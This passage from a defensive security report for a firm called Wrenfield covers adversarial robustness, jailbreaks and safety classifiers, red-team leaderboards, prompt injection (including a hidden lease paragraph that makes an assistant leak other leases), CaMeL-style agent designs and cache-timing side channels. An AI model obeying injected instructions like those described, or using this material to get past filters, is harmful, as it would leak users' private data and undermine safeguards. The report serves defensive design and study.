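| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4 levels per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel also reports larger losses of 8 to 29 points compared with the best ordinary classifier of any kind. Those figures partly reflect weaker architectures, so the table's figures are a fairer estimate of the loss from adversarial training.

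A loss of four points would mean 400 more mistakes in every 10,000 invoices. Wrenfield should accept that only if it expects forgers to attack the classifier itself. Otherwise it would probably do better to have a person check the largest invoices.

When attackers can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison labels 75.3% of attacked pictures correctly. It scores 93.6% on ordinary pictures, while the best ordinary model scores 99.5%. A perfect score under attack isn't realistic, because the changes sometimes alter a picture so much that its label no longer fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people label only about 90% of attacked pictures correctly. It estimated that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years of computing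 on 25,000 of the most powerful chips.

### A guarantee, but only for small distances

Adversarial training can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no attack of a certain size can succeed against a classifier built like this:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
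2. Run an existing classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

If the winning label has probability pA and the runner-up pB, no change shorter than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

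The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so most of them keep their labels. In the worst case, a change of length 0.3 would cut the winning label's share from 90% to 75%. Cutting it to 50% would take a change of length 0.64.

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, but 0.64 is a small distance. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An attacker could change one value by up to 163 of 255 brightness levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each. If the attacker changed all 150,528 values in a picture equally, each could change by less than half a level.

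The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so it can hold for an invoice that the classifier wrongly labels "genuine". Wrenfield can only estimate pA. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies were labelled "genuine", it could be 99.9% confident that pA was above about 0.87, which reduces R to roughly 0.56. This estimate also requires running the classifier 1,000 times for one invoice.

More noise extends the guarantee but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and it was both right and provably stable to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. At a distance of 3, those figures fell to 44% and 12%.

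No guarantee of this kind covers a text's meaning, because no distance a program can measure matches differences in meaning. "The tenant may sublet" and "the tenant may not sublet" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a paraphrase may share almost no words with the original. A proof could cover every text within three changed words of a given one, but an attacker who can write anything can change more than three.

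### What makes a jailbreak different

A jailbreak is an adversarial input with which a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone else plants instructions in data the model reads.

The formula x + δ doesn't describe jailbreaks well. The attacker doesn't need to start from an ordinary input, keep the text short or make it look innocent to a person, since usually nobody reads it before it reaches the model. Testers also can't measure success by checking for a single wrong label. They have to judge how much useful detail an answer contains, because it may be too vague to help anyone.

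A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two jailbreaks Anthropic's researchers tested on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers and couldn't tell which were wrong, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of limited use.

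The vendor's model is a more attractive jailbreak target than Wrenfield's own model because it is stronger. Attackers also have less reason to jailbreak Wrenfield's model, since they could download its public base and retrain that to stop refusing.

### Filters around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes one system of input and output filters in detail. The system's "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

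The researchers gave the list to a model that had not been trained to refuse requests, and it wrote thousands of harmful and harmless examples. They added translations, paraphrases and known kinds of jailbreak, then trained two filters on the result. The input filter reads the request, and the output filter updates its score with each token of the answer and can stop the model mid-sentence. When a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples.

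Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system. They offered up to $15,000 to outsiders who could get an early version to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But that version was impractical because it refused far too many harmless requests.

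When tested with automated attacks about chemical weapons, the model refused 14% of them without filters and over 95% with a more usable version of the filters. This version increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These are good results, but this version did not go through 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, as the earlier one did.

The contest also exposed a programming error outside the filters that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. That is close to 100 words, enough for several steps of a procedure. A reviewer should therefore check what the user receives as well as what the filter decided.

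The 2026 system checks each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. It also uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of numbers the model already computed while writing. In one example Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate model. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger filter. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's score and the filter's score.

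Cunningham and colleagues developed this design in stages. In the table, a flaw counts as serious if a jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Added computation (older filters = 100) | Serious flaws found | Test queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
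| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system adds only 3.5% as much computation as the older filters did. If those added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add less than 1%.

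The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Some customers will also see more refusals than average, because the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did.

The tests are weak evidence that the final system is safer than the one before it. If it had the same rate of serious flaws as the system in the third row, testers would still have found at most one in 198,000 queries almost half the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the final system in about 1,700 hours. But paid testers had not found one in the third system either, and experts working outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort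 and automated tools.

### What outside testers have found

By the end of 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though they were becoming harder to find in some models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart.

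Much of this effort has gone into a few subjects. In the tests Davies describes, a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly cites research in which larger language models weren't consistently more robust. A buyer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the best protected.

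The newest broad comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced tester, then tried them on questions about four kinds of weapons and about cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one subject. The cost figures are for random search, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the lower bound for the last two models.

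| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Scoring errors can't explain a gap this wide. The automated graders rarely marked a failed attack as a success (2.3% of the time in a check against human judgement) but missed nearly a quarter of real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. FAR.AI has helped Anthropic test its filters, but it ran the same attacks on all four models.

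A model update may protect against attacks in one subject without helping in others. Ten of the biological attacks worked on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better than the older one in the other subjects.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are less conclusive, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks and left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. In February 2026, before these two models came out, AISI announced an automated attack of this adaptive kind, which produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok and Gemini lacked protections their rivals had, but weaker evidence that the rivals would withstand a determined attacker.

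Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they can do. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for grading jailbreaks that could aid cyberattacks. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. The group is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale yet. Emphasizing added ability is sensible because a jailbreak that produces a widely available attack tool matters much less than one that produces a new exploit.

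### Why the attacker has to know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Testing a filter on a list of old jailbreaks shows only whether it recognises those jailbreaks, but an attacker will notice what the filter blocks and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

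In earlier research on images, too, stronger attacks kept breaking defences that had seemed to work, which is partly why Cohen and colleagues wrote their proof.

A reviewer needs an adaptive test to see whether a defence can fail, and an estimate of the time or money it takes to make it fail. One objection to adaptive tests is that they are unfair, because researchers give themselves ample computing power and, in some tests, the model's weights, while real attackers have budgets and may lose their accounts. For this reason, a 90% success rate should not be read as the chance that Wrenfield's next attacker will succeed. Adaptive tests are still useful because a defence that works only while nobody studies it will get weaker as people do, and attackers can share what they learn.

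### Filters, layers and accounts

A single filter is cheap and easy to maintain, but an attacker needs to find only one blind spot to get past it. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, including filters on the model's input, reasoning and output.

Suppose a model's own refusals, an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Now suppose each layer still misses 10% overall, but 5% of attacks are of a kind that none of them detects, and their errors on the rest are independent. About 5% of attacks then get through, which is 50 times as many.

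Layers are likely to fail together in several situations:

- They learned from the same examples, or from a list of rules that omits the same danger.
- They are versions of the same underlying model.
- They all see the same incomplete text, for example only the latest message in a conversation.
- They depend on one piece of software that lets requests through when it crashes or runs out of time.

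Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate filter overlapped less than those of two separate filters, even though all had learned from similar data. Adding a different kind of layer is therefore better than adding another of the same kind. Wrenfield could build a probe for its own model but not for the vendor's, because it can't see that model's internal activations. It can still filter the vendor model's inputs and outputs.

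If a larger filter reads only what a smaller one flags, any attack that fools the smaller one gets through. If the smaller filter misses 2% of attacks and the larger one misses 5% of those it receives, the pair misses about 7%, more than the smaller filter would miss alone. This arrangement saves computation and reduces wrongful refusals, because both filters have to flag a request before the system refuses it. Letting any filter refuse requests by itself stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Three filters that each wrongly refuse 0.1% of requests could together wrongly refuse up to 0.3%.

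Filters check each exchange separately, so an attacker can keep trying. A vendor can respond at the account level by counting blocked attempts and then slowing, questioning or suspending the customer. If the vendor suspended accounts after 50 blocked requests, and the filters blocked nearly every attempt, an attacker who needed 198,000 attempts would need almost 4,000 accounts. Limits on repeated attempts would delay the search further.

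Suspending accounts over blocked requests does nothing against an attacker who arrives with a working jailbreak, bought from someone else or developed on another model, because no filter flags the requests and the account looks normal. It can also lock out honest users, such as a safety officer at a chemical plant who asks about toxic gases every day, so a person should review the blocked requests before closing an account.

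The vendor acts against whole accounts and may treat all 2,000 of Wrenfield's customers as one account, so one customer's failed jailbreaks could cut off everyone else. Wrenfield should count blocked requests for each customer and suspend offenders itself. If the vendor accepts an identifier for each end user, Wrenfield should send one with every request so that the vendor can block one person without blocking Wrenfield.

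## Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that a model mistakes for instructions from its user or operator. In a direct injection, the person using the model enters the text. In an indirect injection, an attacker puts it in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an e-mail or a lease.

A direct injection can look just like a jailbreak, and the same message can be both. It's easiest to tell these attacks apart by asking whose interests they harm:

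| Attack | Who writes the text | Who is harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The people the safeguards protect | A customer gets instructions for making a weapon |
| Direct injection | The user | The company running the application | A customer talks a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount |
| Indirect injection | A third party | The user, or the user's employer | A tenant's lease makes Wrenfield's assistant send out the property firm's files |

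*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) uses one term for both direct and indirect injection. But it points out that users have no reason to attack an e-mail assistant that has only the access they already have, so Wrenfield should worry mostly about indirect injection. Criminals are already developing tools for it, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

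### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work here

Prompt injection gets its name from SQL injection, the kind of attack in which a specially written key could change LiteLLM's database command.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the key, and sends the key separately. The database never interprets the key as part of the command, so if an attacker enters SQL as the key, the database only searches for a key matching that text.

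A language model has no such gap, because it receives the system prompt and the lease as one sequence of tokens. Wrenfield can put labels around the lease, but the labels are also tokens, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), concludes that there may never be a complete fix. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that others can trick into using its powers for them.

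### How one lease could leak the others

Suppose the property firm's employee asks the assistant how much notice a tenant must give, and tells it to e-mail the answer to the tenant. The tenant has hidden a paragraph in the lease that tells the assistant to find the firm's other leases and attach them to the e-mail. Wrenfield could stop the attack at any of these steps:

| What happens | Control | How the control could fail |
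|---|---|---|
| The employee uploads the lease | Keep only visible text, and scan it for instructions | The tenant uses visible small print and unusual wording |
| The web application adds the lease to the prompt | Mark the lease as untrusted | The model obeys the paragraph anyway |
| The model asks to search for other leases | Switch off the search tool for questions about one document | Some questions need several documents |
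| The document store returns the leases | Limit the assistant to documents the employee chose for this task | The employee chose a whole folder |
| The model writes an e-mail with the leases attached | Allow only confirmed recipients and chosen attachments | The model pastes the leases into the message instead |
| The client program sends the e-mail | Show the employee the full message and ask for approval | The employee approves it without reading it |

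A list of confirmed recipients would block e-mail to strangers but not this attack, because the attacker is the person the employee meant to write to. The identity checks also all succeed, because the employee is allowed to open every lease involved. Reviewers therefore need to check which data each recipient may receive, as well as who may receive e-mail.

Attackers often need several tries before an injection works. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which can expose an attack early. Wrenfield should raise an alert if the document store rejects a search that the employee's question didn't require.

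### Making the model less likely to obey

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several defences that try to stop the model from following injected text. Developers can train the model to give instructions in documents less authority than those from its user or operator. An application can mark or encode untrusted text, or repeat the real task after it. A separate model can remove suspicious passages before the main model reads them. A list of banned phrases is a poor substitute because attackers can always reword an instruction.

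These defences have improved a lot. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July, using a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
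| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Opus 5's attack success rate for a single attempt was 0.2%. Even at that low rate, an attacker who sent one doctored invoice to each of Wrenfield's 2,000 customers could expect about four successes. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) similarly writes that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been over 99%. It was probably lower because nearly every attack fails in some situations, while others are easy to exploit.

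The results also depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the per-attempt success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. VentureBeat also found in Opus 4.6's system card that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that in a graphical one the attacker had a 57.1% chance of succeeding by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

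The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios against Anthropic's browser agent running the newer model. Even if those scenarios fairly represented real ones, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2.3%.

A model may get a perfect score on a prompt injection test just because the test is too easy. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 without extra defences, and none worked. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker had a 20.8% chance of success against the same model within 15 attempts. People can also invent attacks that aren't in any benchmark. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts and succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The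 participants could see the whole conversation, which most real attackers can't.

In that competition, a model's resistance to injection depended more on its family and training method than on its general ability. Wrenfield therefore can't assume that its fine-tuned model resists injection as well as the vendor's, and needs to test both.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Other defences assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the tools and data that the current task needs. An assistant that summarises leases doesn't need access to e-mail. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion involving Willison: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once Wrenfield's assistant had read the tenant's lease, it could do only what Wrenfield would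 let the tenant do.

Tool permissions have to cover every way that data can leave, including ways that are easy to overlook. For example, if the web page displays remote images in the assistant's answers, an injected instruction can make the assistant put private data in an image's web address. The employee's browser then sends that data out when it tries to load the image. Wrenfield can prevent this by not loading remote images.

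In 2026, the security company Check Point demonstrated a less obvious attack on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's agents run code in containers, isolated workspaces that shouldn't be able to communicate across accounts. But TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the containers could all reach one internal service, where one account's agent could leave text for another's to read. The victim first had to use a prompt or shared conversation supplied by the attacker. ChatGPT then fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering the victim normally.

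OpenAI has closed this route, and the report describes a demonstration rather than a known theft. Separating the accounts' storage would have blocked the transfer, and disconnecting Gmail when a task didn't need it would have protected the messages. Restricting who could receive e-mail wouldn't have helped, because the agent never sent any.

Human approval works best for rare actions with serious consequences. People who approve dozens of messages a day tend to stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful person can miss data hidden in non-printing characters. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments, because a model misled by an injected prompt could summarize them inaccurately.

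Wrenfield can also decide what the assistant will do before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict agents in this or similar ways:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through documents, but the assistant can't answer questions about them either |
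| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own file misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
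| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Inject instructions through the data that remains |

All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They achieve this by making agents less flexible, which is a small loss for most e-mail tasks because the employee's request usually determines the steps. The loss matters more for a programming agent, which often has to read an error message before it can choose its next step.

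### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known code-then-execute system. It has a privileged model that plans, a quarantined model that reads untrusted data, and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. For the employee's question about the lease, the privileged model might write:

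```
lease   = open_document("lease")
answer  = ask_quarantined("How much notice must the tenant give?", lease)
address = confirmed_address("tenant")
send_email(address, answer)
```

These lines set the control flow, which is the choice and order of tool calls. The privileged model writes them using only the employee's request and a description of what the tools do. The quarantined model then reads the lease, but it has no tools and can only return an answer. If the hidden paragraph causes it to return a request for the other leases, the request has no effect because no line in the program searches for them.

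The data flow, the values passed from one line to the next, still needs protection. If the employee had asked the assistant to use the e-mail address in the lease, the quarantined model would have had to find the address, so a forged lease could have directed the e-mail to anyone. Willison, who proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023, says the CaMeL paper showed him this flaw in it.

CaMeL deals with the flaw by tagging every value with its source and with who may read it. It calls these tags capabilities. If the program calculates a new value from old ones, the interpreter carries their restrictions over. It then checks the tags against a security policy before each tool call. Wrenfield could write a policy with two rules for e-mail:

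- The address must come from a trusted source, or the employee must approve it.
- The recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message.

The first rule would stop the e-mail to the forged address. The second would stop the assistant from sending other tenants' leases to this tenant, even if the employee's question had required the program to open them all.

The privileged model never receives the documents, so Wrenfield could use the vendor's stronger model for planning and its own model for reading. Customers' contracts would then stay on Wrenfield's servers.

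### How much work CaMeL still gets done

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a system defended by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%.

Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers had to adapt the software for their comparison, which may explain part of the gap. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands found that CaMeL's completion rate on banking tasks halved, to 18 of 48 runs, when they switched on its security policies. With the policies off, some attacks succeeded.

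Stronger models lose less performance when they have to plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without security policies on a different set of industrial tasks. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the program couldn't add a step after seeing the data. Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance, since they have to plan for every pop-up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of CaMeL for such agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

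These tests used different models, tasks and policies, so Wrenfield can't predict its own loss from them. It could start with a fixed plan and add tags later. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a step that the task's plan would never contain. A fixed plan alone should therefore stop about two-thirds of those attacks, but real attackers would concentrate on the other third.

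### What CaMeL doesn't protect

- **The content of an answer.** The lease can still make the quarantined model report the wrong notice period, and the program will send that answer to the tenant.
- **The choice between planned steps.** If the program e-mails one person when a lease has expired and another when it hasn't, a doctored lease can determine who gets the message. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.
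- **Tasks in which the document gives the orders.** An employee might ask an assistant to pay a bill as the attached file instructs. Garby and colleagues' own system, which also tracks where data came from, failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, and both were of this kind. CaMeL's developers treat such cases as outside its scope.
- **The request itself.** *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as a gap. An employee who pastes an attacker's text into a request gives it to the privileged model.
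- **Indirect leaks.** Whether a step runs can reveal something about secret data. Garby and colleagues found a case in which CaMeL failed to tag a value because the program had skipped the line that would have changed it. They also showed that an attacker could learn one yes-or-no fact each time CaMeL retried a blocked program. Twenty such facts are enough to identify any whole number up to a million.
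- **Messages between agents.** If Wrenfield's assistant passed its summary of a lease to a separate e-mail agent as part of an instruction, that agent would treat the tenant's words as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that 0.2% of attacks succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. None succeeded once the agents also had to pass data separately from instructions.

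Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, employees will have to approve so many actions that they may stop checking each one.

### Can anyone prevent prompt injection completely?

The argument that nobody can prevent it has four premises:

1. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.
2. Only training makes it treat them differently.
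3. Training leaves exceptions, and testers can't try every possible wording.
4. Attackers can keep looking for an exception, and one may be enough.

If all four are true, a model that reads untrusted text will sometimes follow instructions in it. The first two are true of current language models, though a future design might keep instructions and data apart.

The falling success rates are the best evidence against the third premise, but they show only that exceptions are getting rarer. Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested with adaptive attacks, which is a reason to expect more exceptions than a fixed benchmark reveals. The fourth premise is weaker for Wrenfield than for a browser agent, because a tenant may have only one chance to submit a lease, while an attacker can test a public web page against an agent repeatedly.

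The argument is convincing for current models, but it doesn't follow that an attacker can make the whole system do anything. If the interpreter blocks one tenant's lease from being sent to another, it will do so even when the lease has completely misled the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that reviewers can check explicit policies and the code that enforces them against a specification, which they can't do with a model's judgement. Such enforcement works only if the policy is right and every action has to pass through the check. The ChatGPT demonstration succeeded because data could leave by a route that the isolation between accounts didn't cover.

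Limits on actions also can't ensure that an answer is correct. The property firm could lose a tenant or a court case over a wrong notice period, even if the assistant sends it to the right person. For such answers, Wrenfield could use ordinary software to copy the clause the assistant relied on directly from the lease and show it with the answer, so that the employee can compare the two.

Wrenfield can reasonably offer e-mail if it fixes the recipient and the permitted documents before the model reads the lease. It should not let the assistant pay invoices unless a person checks the payee and the amount against a source other than the invoice. David C advises that a language model may not be a good fit for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

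## Leaks through caches, response times and detailed outputs

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret through a side channel, without making the model reveal it or do anything wrong. A side channel leaks information through how a system behaves, such as how quickly it answers, rather than through the content of its answers. At Wrenfield, the attacker might be another customer who times his own requests, or a stranger on the property firm's Wi-Fi who has no account but watches encrypted traffic.

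### When a fast reply reveals another customer's text

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. Prompt caching stores the results of that work so that a later prompt with the same beginning can reuse them and the answer starts sooner. The match has to be exact and start at the first token of the prompt.

Every prompt at Wrenfield starts with the same system prompt, so caching saves work on every request. The lease follows the system prompt. Suppose a rival landlord, also a customer, has a copy of a draft lease and wants to know whether the property firm is working on it. He uploads the draft and times the reply. If all customers share one cache and the reply is unusually fast, someone else has recently sent that draft. He has to do this before the provider deletes the cached work, which happens after about five minutes to 24 hours (Sun and Xiao, 2026, *Where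 the Savings Go*). He gets only one clean attempt, because his own upload puts the draft in the cache.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether real services had this weakness:

1. From one account, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times, to get it into the cache.
2. From another account, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% and timed the first token.
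3. They also timed a completely new random prompt, which could not be in the cache.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind and checked whether the suspected cache hits were faster.

The check measures the largest gap between the shares of suspected hits and new prompts that have been answered by any given time. If the gap were largest at 400 milliseconds, when 60% of the suspected hits but only 20% of the new prompts had been answered, it would be 40 percentage points. With 250 times of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap of 30 points or more in fewer than one in 100 million tests, which is roughly the standard of proof Gu and colleagues set.

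Researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and detected that seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared caches between unrelated customers. OpenAI shared the cache for a model that converts text into numbers for searching, but kept the cache for GPT-4o mini, a chat model, within each organisation, as its documentation said. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings, such as ending sharing between organisations.

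A provider may cache prompts even if a timing test finds no cache. DeepSeek said it cached prompts, but Gu and colleagues couldn't detect this from its response times. They also failed to reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token, so the practical risk was that an attacker who already had a text could confirm that someone else had sent it.

Commercial APIs now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account, according to Sun and Xiao. That protects Wrenfield from the vendor's other customers, but it doesn't protect Wrenfield's 2,000 customers from each other, because they all reach the vendor through Wrenfield's account.

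### Separate caches, and why hiding the hits fails

The leak occurs because the cache identifies stored work by its text alone, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains. Adding a salt, a secret value that differs for each customer, prevents this by giving two customers who send the same text different identifiers. The inference server vLLM accepts a salt with each request. Wrenfield's gateway knows which customer is calling, so it should choose the salt and ignore any that a customer supplies.

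Wrenfield may not be able to set a salt on the vendor's API, but it could get much the same effect by putting a random code for each customer between the system prompt and the lease. Customers would still share the cached system prompt, but their requests could not match text cached after another customer's code. Wrenfield would lose cache savings only when two customers uploaded the same document, which should be rare.

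Sun and Xiao show that a provider can't hide hits in a shared cache by delaying each one until it looks like a miss, because the requests queued behind a hit still finish sooner. On an otherwise idle server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can detect this by sending a few tiny requests just before and after the one being tested and watching when they finish.

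Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on one server at up to half its capacity. A single test could detect whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. It was at least 98 percentage points more likely to answer "cached" when the text was there than when it wasn't. In another experiment, the attacker knew when the victim would ask a question and tried to work out which of four passages the victim's software had retrieved. The attacker was right 85% to 97% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

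These were the researchers' own servers, and a larger service can be harder to attack. When four servers took requests in turn, a single test for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11. But honest customers also benefited less from caching, because their requests often went to a server that hadn't stored their text. Sun and Xiao prove that this trade-off is general. If customers' activity leaks nothing, no ordinary customer can get faster answers from work done for someone else, and only the provider keeps the savings.

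### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted packets

Most assistants stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length. In an example from Cloudflare's *AIサービスでトークン長のサイドチャネル攻撃を軽減する* (2024), a 95-byte packet carried the four letters "port" and the next packet, of 93 bytes, carried "ug". An eavesdropper who knows that the rest of each packet takes up 91 bytes can subtract that from the packet size to find the length of every token.

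In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to guess the words from such lengths. According to Cloudflare, they could reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55% under ideal conditions.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to infer only the topic, using both packet sizes and the time between packets. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each 100 times to 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

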